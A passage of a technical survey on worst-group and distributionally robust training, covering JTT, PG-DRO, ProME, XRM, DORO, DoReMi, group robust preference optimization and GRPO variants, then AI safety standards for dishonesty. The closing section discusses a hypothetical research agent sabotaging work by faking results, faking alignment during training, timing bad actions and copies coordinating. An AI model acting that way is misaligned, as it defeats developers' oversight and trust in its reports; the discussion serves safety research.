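With strong regularization, an ERM network makes many of its training errors on rare groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use those errors in place of group labels. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the average loss, but stop after T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies (the error set).
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
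4. Train a second network on the average loss over this new set.

Training of the first network has to stop early, because a network that fitted all the data would leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds the best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100, with a strong ℓ2 penalty.

The error set there contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The proportions that Liu and colleagues report imply that it also contained roughly 70 landbirds on water, 140 waterbirds on water and a handful of landbirds on land. Copying these pictures 100 times raises the share of waterbirds on land in the training set from 1.2% to about 16%. More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy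 from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every picture in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters rather than the particular pictures.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy. The last column is JTT's gain over ERM as a share of group DRO's gain.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
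| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap. The abstract on the conference website gives 85%, but these results don't support that figure. JTT's average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best method's on each dataset. Its CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because simply balancing the two classes also matches group DRO there. JTT did worst on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, about twice its share of the data.

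CVaR also concentrates on high-loss examples, but it did much worse than JTT. It reselects those examples at every step instead of choosing them once, as JTT does. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1%; when they recomputed it every 50 epochs, it was 88.6%. They don't have a theoretical explanation for why a fixed set works better.

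### Estimating group probabilities

If the shortcut is known, a developer can label it in a small sample and train a classifier to recognize it elsewhere. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, do this in a method called PG-DRO, and they keep the classifier's uncertainty. If the classifier gives a landbird's background a 70% probability of being land and 30% of being water, the picture counts as 0.7 of an example in one group and 0.3 in the other. The objective is

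min over θ of [ max over g of { (1/ñ_g) × Σ_i Q_ig × ℓ_i + C / √ñ_g } ]

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i, Q_ig is the probability that it belongs to group g, and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities over all examples. The last term is the allowance for small groups from 2019. If every probability is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to group DRO.

PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% on CelebA with group labels on 988 pictures, or 5% of the validation set. Group DRO reached 88.7% with labels on all 182,637 training and validation pictures. Group DRO's result varied by 1.5 points between runs, so the two are effectively tied, but PG-DRO used less than 1% as many labels. On Waterbirds, where 5% of the validation set is only about 60 pictures, PG-DRO scored 89.2% and group DRO with full labels scored 90.7%.

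Ghosal and Li also ran group DRO on the most probable group for each picture, using the same classifier and the same 5% of labels. This version scored 87.5% on both datasets, so keeping the probabilities added about two points. Predicting the groups therefore accounts for most of the saving in labels. Backgrounds and gender are easy to recognize in a photograph, and PG-DRO should do worse when the feature that defines the group is hard to detect. It also can't help with a shortcut nobody has thought of.

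### ProME

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, return to JTT's idea of finding the difficult examples, but they use a graded measure and take it from the network they are training. For a task with two classes, the method works as follows:

1. Train briefly on the average loss. The network turns each input into a vector of length one. The average vector of each class, rescaled to length one, is that class's prototype, and the network predicts the class with the more similar prototype.
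2. Compute a margin for each training example, which is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other one. A waterbird on water might have a margin of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and a waterbird on land 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.
3. Split the data in half at the median margin. Continue training on the mean of the two halves' losses, plus penalties for differences between the halves.
4. Save the network at several points. For each saved version, fit a new last layer on the validation set with all groups weighted equally, and keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

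One of the penalties is the variance of the two losses. Because there are only two, the higher loss equals the mean plus the square root of the variance. For example, losses of 0.2 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, and 0.4 + √0.04 = 0.6. Penalizing the variance therefore gives extra weight to the half with the higher loss.

Wang and colleagues prove that this also limits the loss on the true groups, provided each group's distribution is close to that of one of the halves. That condition fails badly on Waterbirds, where the lower half contains about 2,400 pictures, of which at most 56 can be waterbirds on land. The distribution of that group is therefore at least 0.97 away from that of the lower half, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

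ProME's reported worst-group accuracy is 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. A controlled experiment on Waterbirds suggests that the inferred groups contribute little to the Waterbirds figure:

| How the first stage forms and uses the halves | Before the new last layer | After the new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, from the network in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Loss, from the network in training | 81.2% | 91.6% |
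| Margin, from a separate fixed network | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| Margin, but without the penalties | 73.0% | 90.7% |

The variants differ by up to 12 points at first. After step 4 they differ by little more than one point, which is within the variation between runs. Removing the penalties, which were the only use of the two halves, did not harm the final result. Step 4 applies the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues to several saved networks instead of one.

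The new last layer works better when fitted on held-out data, as Kirichenko and colleagues also found. ProME's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5% with validation data and 73.8% with group-balanced training data. On CelebA, where the smallest training group is much larger, the difference was under two percentage points.

### What the validation labels contribute

JTT uses validation labels only to choose settings such as T, λ and the penalty, but that choice decides whether it works. Liu and colleagues repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels:

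| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

When JTT was selected by average accuracy, it did worse than the ERM networks in the earlier table, which Liu and colleagues had tuned for the worst group. Selecting by average accuracy favors weaker penalties and longer training, which make upweighting less effective. Relatively few group labels are enough to avoid this. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 pictures), JTT still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, though with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%.

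The largest early test without any group labels was *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covered over 10,000 models trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 60.1% for JTT, 59.9% for ERM and 57.8% for CVaR. JTT and CVaR, which both focus on high-loss examples, therefore gained essentially nothing over ERM. Methods that balance the classes did better. Group DRO with classes in place of groups reached 64.5%, and retraining the last layer reached 66.2%.

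Yang and colleagues had selected these models by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class. On six of the datasets, models chosen this way had worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below that of the best model for the worst group. For models chosen by overall accuracy, the gap was 15.0 points. Worst-class accuracy is a good guide when the rare group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. It is less sensitive to a small group within a large class. Landbirds on water are 5% of the landbirds in the Waterbirds training set, so an error rate of 20% among them would lower the accuracy for landbirds by only one point.

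### Inferring groups without any labels

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, remove human group labels from the validation set too. They make a pair of networks rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, so that their mistakes reveal the rare groups:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each. Every training example is then new to one of the two networks.
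2. During training, compare each example's label with the prediction of the network that hasn't trained on it. If that network confidently predicts another class, replace the label with the prediction. With two classes and a confidence of p, the probability of doing so is 2p − 1, or 80% at a confidence of 90%. The wrong labels teach the other network the same shortcut.
3. Among different settings, keep the pair of networks with the most replaced labels.
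4. Mark every training and validation example that either network misclassifies according to its original label. Combine this mark with the class to get the groups, and run group DRO on them.

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, was 80.4% with these inferred groups, 80.5% with human-labelled groups and about 68% with only class labels.

XRM assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, which the data cannot confirm. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two datasets of colored digits that are statistically identical once the training data are pooled, so no method could distinguish them from the pooled data. When the digit's shape was the reliable feature at test time, XRM followed by group DRO reached 71% accuracy and ERM reached 37%. When color was the reliable feature, XRM fell to 57% and ERM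 reached 85%. The standard benchmarks suit XRM because their designers chose shortcuts that networks readily learn.

Wang and colleagues compare published results according to which group labels each method uses, and the table shows a selection of these results. The studies used different training and tuning procedures, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Mean |
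|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data, and validation to choose settings | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 83.4% |
| Validation, to fit the last layer and choose settings | ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| Validation, to fit the last layer and choose settings | ERM with a new last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| Validation, to choose settings | JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 79.0% |
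| None | XRM, then group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% | 83.1% |
| None | ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 59.1% |

Group labels on the training data now seem to add little on these benchmarks. Even with all of them, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. A modest set of validation examples with group labels is enough to match group DRO. Doing without the validation labels as well requires guessing correctly which feature is the shortcut.

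### Wrong labels look like a rare group

As Duchi and colleagues warned, objectives that emphasize high-loss examples also emphasize mislabeled ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples have wrong labels and a loss of 3, 10 belong to a rare group and have a loss of 2, and the other 940 have a loss of 0.1. CVaR at 5% is then the average loss on the 50 mislabeled examples, which is 3. Lowering the rare group's loss from 2 to 0 would not change it, and the model can reduce it only by learning the wrong labels.

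JTT has the same weakness. If its first network misclassifies all 60 high-loss examples, five out of six examples in the error set are mislabelled. With λ = 100, the mislabelled examples would make up 72% of the second network's training data. Chen (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, found annotation errors in the set that JTT upweights. Removing outliers before upweighting matched or improved on JTT's accuracy.

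In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) build a similar step into DRO itself. They found that DRO performed poorly and erratically on large, real datasets, and identified outliers as a direct cause. At each update, DORO sets aside the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR, or DRO with a χ² ball, to the rest. With ε = 5% in the example, it discards the 50 mislabelled examples. The worst 5% of the remaining 950 then consists of the 10 from the rare group and 37.5 ordinary ones, with a mean loss of (10 × 2 + 37.5 × 0.1) / 47.5 = 0.5. The rare group now has 21% of the weight. In their experiments, DORO improved the performance and stability of DRO.

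Whether DORO works depends on ε and on which examples have the higher losses. At ε = 6%, DORO would discard the rare group along with the wrong labels. If the rare group had a loss of 3 and the wrong labels a loss of 2, then even at ε = 5% DORO would discard all 10 rare examples and keep 10 of the wrong labels.

Newer theory gives firmer guarantees, but for simpler models. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, allow an adversary to inspect the training data and replace any fraction ε of it. Because CVaR and similar objectives are sensitive to outliers, they use a Wasserstein ball instead. For linear models with a convex loss whose slope is bounded, they turn the problem into ordinary training with a penalty, and update the model using a method for estimating averages from corrupted data. The resulting error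 in the robust objective is at most proportional to √ε, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) proves that another method, which filters out the worst-fitting examples, converges if filtering removes the outliers' influence as the data grow.

No filter can guarantee protection for an unlabeled group that is smaller than the share of errors the filter must tolerate. If up to 5% of the data may be arbitrarily wrong, a group of 1% could consist entirely of errors, and the training data alone can't rule this out. Group labels can distinguish a rare group from errors. If the 50 wrong labels in the example all fall in the common group, that group's mean loss is (50 × 3 + 940 × 0.1) / 990 = 0.25, compared with 2 for the rare group, so group DRO puts its weight on the rare group.

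## 2019 to 2026: worst-group objectives in language model training

The studies described so far concern classifiers, which choose one label from a short list. A language model that generates text is trained in stages, which include pretraining on a large body of text, fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences and, often, reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried worst-group objectives at every stage, with topics, data sources, tokens, people or prompts as the groups. Only some of these studies measured whether the worst group improved.

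### A loss that stays above zero

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Text can't be predicted perfectly. If two continuations are equally likely, the best possible average loss is log 2, or about 0.69, and a model can get below that only by memorizing the text.

The first obstacle for group DRO in 2019 was that training loss fell close to zero in every group. This doesn't happen to a language model that reads each document only once, because it is always predicting new text and its loss stays well above zero. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained models with 8 billion parameters whose loss on new text, averaged over 22 data sources, was between 1.40 and 1.64. At that level, some group always has a clearly positive loss to reduce, even without a strong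 penalty or early stopping.

The argument weakens when the model sees the same text repeatedly. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of the largest models increasingly have more computing power than data, so they train on some sources several times. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a much smaller dataset, which is even easier to memorize.

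A language model's loss can't reach zero, and the lowest achievable loss differs from one kind of text to another. This creates a new problem for worst-group objectives, because the group with the highest loss may simply be the least predictable one.

### Topics as groups, and why to subtract a reference loss

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) were the first to encounter this problem, in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They trained on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news, then tested on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

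A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32. When reviews made up 10% of the training data and news the rest, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. The number of reviews was the same in both cases, 500,000 sentences, so the added news did the damage. (A little news helped. The harm became large only when reviews fell below about 40% of the data.)

Oren and colleagues used a standard topic model to sort the sentences into ten topics, which served as the groups. Their objective, topic CVaR, lets the adversary multiply a topic's share by at most 1/α. With α = 0.2, a topic with 10% of the sentences can receive up to 50% of the weight. The adversary raises the worst topic to its limit, then the next worst, until it has no weight left to assign. Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, to about 37.5, close to the result of the same method when given each sentence's source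 corpus. On hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, perplexity fell by 4 points. The test directly measures performance on the group that average training neglects, but it doesn't give the loss on the worst of the ten topics.

In one further experiment, the adversary could choose individual sentences instead of topics. Perplexity went above 80, because the worst sentences were often garbled ones that resemble no real test data. In another, the adversary chose among topics by their plain loss. Training then concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews, and the model did worse on reviews.

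A small example shows why. Suppose the best possible loss is 4.0 on news and 3.0 on reviews, and the model currently has 4.1 on news and 3.6 on reviews. News has the higher loss, so a worst-group objective would work on news, where the model can gain at most 0.1. It would ignore reviews, where it could gain 0.6. The remedy is to subtract a reference loss R_g for each group:

min over θ of [ max over g of { L_g(θ) − R_g } ]

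The difference is the excess loss. With R_g set to the best possible loss, the excess is 0.1 for news and 0.6 for reviews, so reviews become the worst group. Słowik and Bottou later recommended the same correction for classifiers. Like the allowance for small groups, the correction matters only when the objective takes a maximum over groups, because it can change which group is the worst.

Nobody knows the best possible loss on real text, so Oren and colleagues estimated it for each topic with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one. Such a model overestimates the best loss by a wide margin, but this is harmless if the error is about the same for every topic, because the ranking of topics stays the same. A topic with a larger error gets too little weight.

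### DoReMi: data sources as groups

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to the question of how much text a developer should take from each source. Their main dataset, the Pile, has 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv. DoReMi has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model (280 million parameters) in the ordinary way, on some initial mixture of sources.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO on the excess loss over the reference model. Record the weight of each source at every step.
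3. Average those weights over the whole run, and use them as the sources' shares in the training data of a much larger model, which then trains on the ordinary average loss.

The method discards the robust model and keeps only its group weights. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one.

On the Pile, DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model still had a lower loss than the baseline on all 22 sources, including arXiv. Xie and colleagues suggest that the most and least predictable sources need few examples, and that training on the sources in between also helps with the others. Average accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks rose by 6.5 points.

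They did measure the worst group, as the highest loss on any source:

| Model | Highest loss on any source | Mean loss over sources | Sources better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, default shares (baseline) | 1.71 | 1.64 | |
| 8 billion, DoReMi's shares | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion, default shares (baseline) | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| 1 billion, DoReMi's shares | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
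| 1 billion, the proxy trained with group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

At 8 billion parameters, DoReMi's mixture lowered the highest loss among the sources by 0.25 and the mean loss by 0.24. The worst source therefore benefited about as much as the average one.

The last row matters more for worst-group training because it shows the only model in the table trained on the worst-group objective. That model did worse than ordinary training on every source, whereas the 280-million-parameter proxy had beaten its baseline on 19 of the 22. The loss was around 2, so memorization can't easily explain the reversal, and a loss above zero is evidently not enough to make group DRO work in a large language model. Xie and colleagues suspect the problem is that group DRO applies its weights by multiplying the loss. They suggest that sampling more often from high-weight sources might work better for larger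 models, but they didn't test this, and they hadn't tuned the step size for the weights much.

The choice of reference model is another difficulty. Oren and colleagues fitted a separate reference for each topic, but DoReMi trains one on the whole mixture. If that model neglects a rare source, its loss there is high, and a proxy that is equally bad has an excess loss of zero. The objective then treats the source as if nothing were left to learn. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) raise a related objection in *DoGE*, that DoReMi rewards the proxy for imitating the reference. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice matters, and they improved their results on a second dataset by repeating the procedure, using each round's shares to train the next reference model.

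### Attempts to reproduce DoReMi's gains

Other groups have mostly failed to get similar gains. Fan and colleagues ran DoReMi on seven sources and found that its weights swung widely during training and that its final shares depended on the length of the run. A source's final share differed by 0.08 on average between runs of 10,000 and 50,000 steps (an equal share would be 0.14). Compared with equal shares, the mixture from the 10,000-step run slightly lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, while the mixture from the 50,000-step run raised it on most of them.

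Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, tested DoReMi on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. Compared with weighting the sources equally, DoReMi lowered perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three combinations and raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three. They attribute the failures to DoReMi's implicit assumption that text from one source helps only with that source, since the method raises a source's weight according to that source's own excess loss. Yet Xie and colleagues explain their gains partly by text from one source improving performance on others.

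In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained larger models, with 8 billion parameters, at NVIDIA. On English text, DoReMi's mixture reached an average accuracy of 65.6%, against 65.9% for shares set by hand and 67.1% for UniMax, a simple rule that makes the shares as equal as possible without repeating any source more than a set number of times. DoReMi also did worst on multilingual text. On code, it gave over 80% of the weight to one of 43 programming languages, so Parmar and colleagues didn't train a model on that mixture. Held and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried three versions of DoReMi with different reference mixtures. UniMax did better than all of them, both when data were plentiful and when the model had to repeat them.

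Different baselines probably explain part of the disagreement. DoReMi's large gain was over the Pile's default shares, which the dataset's makers had set by judgment. On the second dataset, Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with equal shares, and its first round only matched them. The later studies used equal or nearly equal shares as the baseline and found them hard to beat.

Three of the four critical studies also propose a rival method, which gives their authors a reason to find fault with DoReMi. All four rely mainly on averages over sources or tasks, so they don't settle whether DoReMi helps the worst source. DoReMi remains a common point of comparison, including in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026).

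### Fine-tuning: tokens and demographic groups

Two methods apply worst-group objectives to fine-tuning. SFT-GO (2025) groups the tokens within each training example by estimated importance. It minimizes a weighted sum of the highest group loss and the ordinary average loss, so a model can't do well just by predicting the filler words in an answer. RobustDebias (2026) uses DRO across demographic groups while fine-tuning models such as BERT, to stop them from picking up stronger social stereotypes from the new data.

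### Groups of people with different preferences

After fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on comparisons, in which a person has seen two answers to a prompt and chosen the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with the loss

−log σ(β × h), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here h measures how much the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one has grown since this stage began, and β is a constant. The loss is 0.69 when the preference has not changed and falls toward zero as it grows.

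When people disagree, minimizing average loss favors the majority. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 10% prefer B. Average loss is lowest when σ(βh) for answer A is 0.9, which gives the majority a loss of 0.11 and the minority a loss of 2.30. The worst-group loss is lowest when the model moves toward neither answer, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the highest DPO loss over such groups, giving each group more weight as its accumulated loss grows. They also add the group to the prompt, so the model can learn to give A to one group and B to the other instead of a compromise to both. The prompt must therefore include the user's group when the model is used, whereas the image classifiers needed group labels only in training.

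Ramesh and colleagues report significantly better results for the worst-performing groups, and smaller differences in loss between groups, on survey data about opinions around the world. They concede that the worst-group objective may be too cautious and lower average performance, so they also study a compromise between worst-group and average performance. They suggest that groups could also be topics or tasks, such as questions that have a true answer and questions that nobody can answer.

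The obstacle from image classification could return at this stage. DPO's loss is a logistic loss, so if the model can fit every comparison, the loss approaches zero in every group. Disagreement between groups would normally prevent that, but when the prompt identifies the group, the model can fit each group's choices separately. In the simplest case that Ramesh and colleagues analyze, only the last layer changes and the problem is a form of logistic regression, where fixed weights lose their effect once the model fits all the data. Whether this happens in practice depends on how long the developer trains the model and how consistent each group's choices are.

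MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, also defines its groups as groups of people but takes more steps. According to Ramesh and colleagues, it first learns a separate reward function for each subpopulation, which scores answers as those people would, and then trains a model to be robust across these rewards. Training with a max-min objective of this kind means raising the lowest group reward, whereas Ramesh and colleagues lower the highest group loss.

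Distributionally robust DPO has a similar name but addresses a different problem, which is that preferences in deployment may differ from those in the training data. Its uncertainty set is a ball around the whole set of comparisons and doesn't use groups, so it can be applied when nobody has recorded who made which choice. As with other such balls, however, the adversary may upweight comparisons where someone clicked the wrong answer instead of those from a minority with consistent preferences.

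### Prompts grouped by success rate

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, each of which receives a reward. The standard method for mathematics problems is Group Relative Policy Optimization. It shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Robust Preference Optimization, but its "group" is a set of answers to one prompt, and it has no worst-group objective. From here on, GRPO means Group Relative Policy Optimization.

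GRPO samples several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward for that prompt's answers, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a single correct answer out of four has an advantage of 1.73, and the three wrong ones have −0.58 each. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

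Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add a worst-group objective to reinforcement learning. They keep a running estimate of each prompt's pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight answers is correct, and use it to sort the prompts into ten groups, each spanning 10 percentage points. As the model improves, a prompt changes groups only once its estimate is clearly past the boundary. Groups with a higher average loss get a larger weight, which multiplies the advantages of their answers.

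The objective is a softened maximum over the B groups:

(1/η) × log Σ_b exp(η × L_b)

The objective is never below the highest group loss and exceeds it by at most (log B)/η, where B is the number of groups. With ten groups and η = 0.65, as in the experiments, the gap can be as large as 3.5. A group whose loss is 1 higher than another's gets 1.9 times the weight, so this adversary spreads weight much more evenly than one that puts it all on the worst group.

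The GRPO loss is also a poor guide to which prompts the model fails. The advantages within each set of answers add up to zero, so before the model has changed, the loss on a prompt is zero, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. This is true whether one or three of four answers were correct. Panaganti and colleagues also divide each group's loss by its share of the prompts so that rare groups can receive high weights, which makes the weights depend on rarity as well as loss.

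In Panaganti and colleagues' experiments, most of the weight went to groups with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%. They call these middle groups the "reasoning frontier", the problems from which the model can currently learn most. The group with the lowest success rate did not gain the most. Favoring the middle groups is sensible for teaching mathematics, since a prompt that the model never solves gives no signal. But the method would help little with a rare kind of question on which the model always fails.

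They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They also tested a second method, which leaves the weights unchanged and varies the number of sampled answers per prompt between 2 and 12, keeping the average at four. The table gives pass@8 on their benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Model size | GRPO | With group weights | Relative gain | With varying numbers of answers | Relative gain |
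|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.7% | 56.1% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.1% | 62.3% | 10.6% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 9.0% | 67.8% | 9.2% |

The group weights added between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points. The second method did about as well without weighting any group's loss more heavily. It is designed to reduce noise by sampling more answers from groups whose updates vary more. If one group's updates have four times the variance of another's, the best allocation samples twice as many answers from it. Much of the benefit of the group weights may likewise come from focusing training on prompts that the model sometimes solves, and less from protecting the worst group.

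All the figures in the table are averages. A worst-group figure for the ten groups would mean little, because measuring progress requires fixed groups and these are based on the model's success rate. When the model learns to solve a prompt, that prompt leaves the lowest group, so the group's pass@8 stays below about 10% however good the model becomes.

Panaganti and colleagues report a worst-group result only in a small study on the MATH benchmark. The worst group's accuracy with a single answer was 33.9% under GRPO, 37.7% under an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% under their own. The earlier form came to focus on about 12 groups, while theirs continued to focus on about 24. This is the most direct evidence so far that a worst-group objective can help a generative model's worst group during reinforcement learning, but it comes from a single benchmark where a program can check every answer.

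## 2018 to 2026: when a low average rate of dishonesty is not enough

Worst-group training often lowers average performance somewhat, and group DRO also needs group labels. A developer whose model already lies very rarely might reasonably skip worst-group training. Whether that is safe depends on how much harm a single lie can do and on whether the remaining lies cluster in one kind of question.

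### When one error is irreversible

A low average rate of dishonesty is a reasonable standard when each lie does only a little harm that someone can later put right, but not when a single lie can do irreversible damage, for example by concealing a fault in a reactor's cooling system. A model that lies once in a million answers still lies about 1,000 times in a billion, and any of those lies could be disastrous. If a model's lies could do irreversible damage, it has to meet a worst-case standard, under which no input may lead to a catastrophic answer.

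This standard is more realistic if it covers only lies, not honest mistakes. No model can be right about everything, but a model that lies already has a better answer and only needs to give it.

Since 2018, AI safety researchers have discussed three main routes to worst-case performance. One is adversarial training, in which a person or another model searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model on those inputs. Later failures may be much harder to find. If finding the Nth failure took 2^N seconds, the 20th would take 12 days and the 30th 34 years. A million people using the model at the same time would together reach 34 years of use in about 18 minutes.

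Verification replaces the search with a mathematical proof that no input produces a bad output. Such proofs are very hard for large networks, and they require an exact definition of a bad output. Nobody has one for dishonesty, which depends on what the model believes. A developer could use a slow, trusted model as the definition and prove that a faster model agrees with it, but would still have to show that the slow model is right.

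Researchers use transparency tools to look inside the network for signs that it would lie under some condition. A skillful lie draws on abilities the model acquired in training, so the parts of the network involved should also be active on ordinary inputs, where researchers can study them. Training against everything the tools detect is risky, though, because it may leave only the lies they can't detect.

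Critics object that a developer can't know when a search for failures is complete. Adversarial training might remove every failure, but the developer would have no strong argument that it had. Transparency tools can catch more failures without showing that none remain.

### Where the average is enough

Some settings don't need a worst-case standard. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use a definition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2021 called a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, k the number of decisions a model makes before its developer can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned model is at most of the order of

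ρ × k × √T

When the questions change, the model may do badly for a while, until retraining corrects it. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constant factors, the loss over a million decisions is at most 100,000, or a tenth of the largest possible loss. Over 100 million decisions it is at most 1%. The bound is useless if the loss from one decision can equal the loss from all the others combined. Like the bound for the group DRO algorithm, the underlying theorem assumes a convex loss, so for neural networks the bound is plausible but not proven.

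Low stakes in this sense don't rule out serious harm, because many small errors can add up if nobody recognizes them as errors. The definition also counts only the total loss. If a model misleads one small group of users for months, the total may be tiny even though that group is served very badly, like the minority users in the speech recognition example.

### A safety case built on an error rate

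Buhl and colleagues show what a low average rate of dishonesty can and can't support. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research inside the company that developed it. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data center. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

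The developer trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The rules should make honest answers the best strategy for both sides. (Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, which Ren and colleagues call accuracy.) The safety case makes four claims:

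| Claim | Main support | If stakes are high |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Evidence that they aren't holding back better ones | Still needed |
| 2. With those strategies, the agent errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | Theory of debate, and reliable human judgments | Still needed |
| 3. In use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε | Continued training on the agent's work | Fails |
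| 4. Errors at rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Serious harm would take many bad actions | Fails |

When the stakes are high, Claim 4 fails by definition, because a few errors can be disastrous. Claim 3 fails because retraining comes after the error, which is too late if the first error does the damage. The developer would instead need evidence that the agent won't behave differently after training, including evidence that it didn't merely pretend to be aligned during training.

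Claim 4 depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage is about one in ten million if sabotage takes ten, but 63% if it takes only one.

Independence is a strong assumption for an agent that might choose when to act badly. An average rate of 0.1% over 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each also permits one run in which every action is bad. Claim 4 therefore needs the limit to hold within each run, which amounts to a worst-group standard with runs as the groups. Buhl and colleagues don't use those terms, but they recognize that the argument depends on keeping the runs isolated, so they reset the data center between runs. They also warn that copies of the same model might coordinate even without communicating.

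Imperfect training also changes the formula for the total loss, which becomes

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. At ε′ = 0.1%, it reaches 1,000 times ρ after a million decisions.

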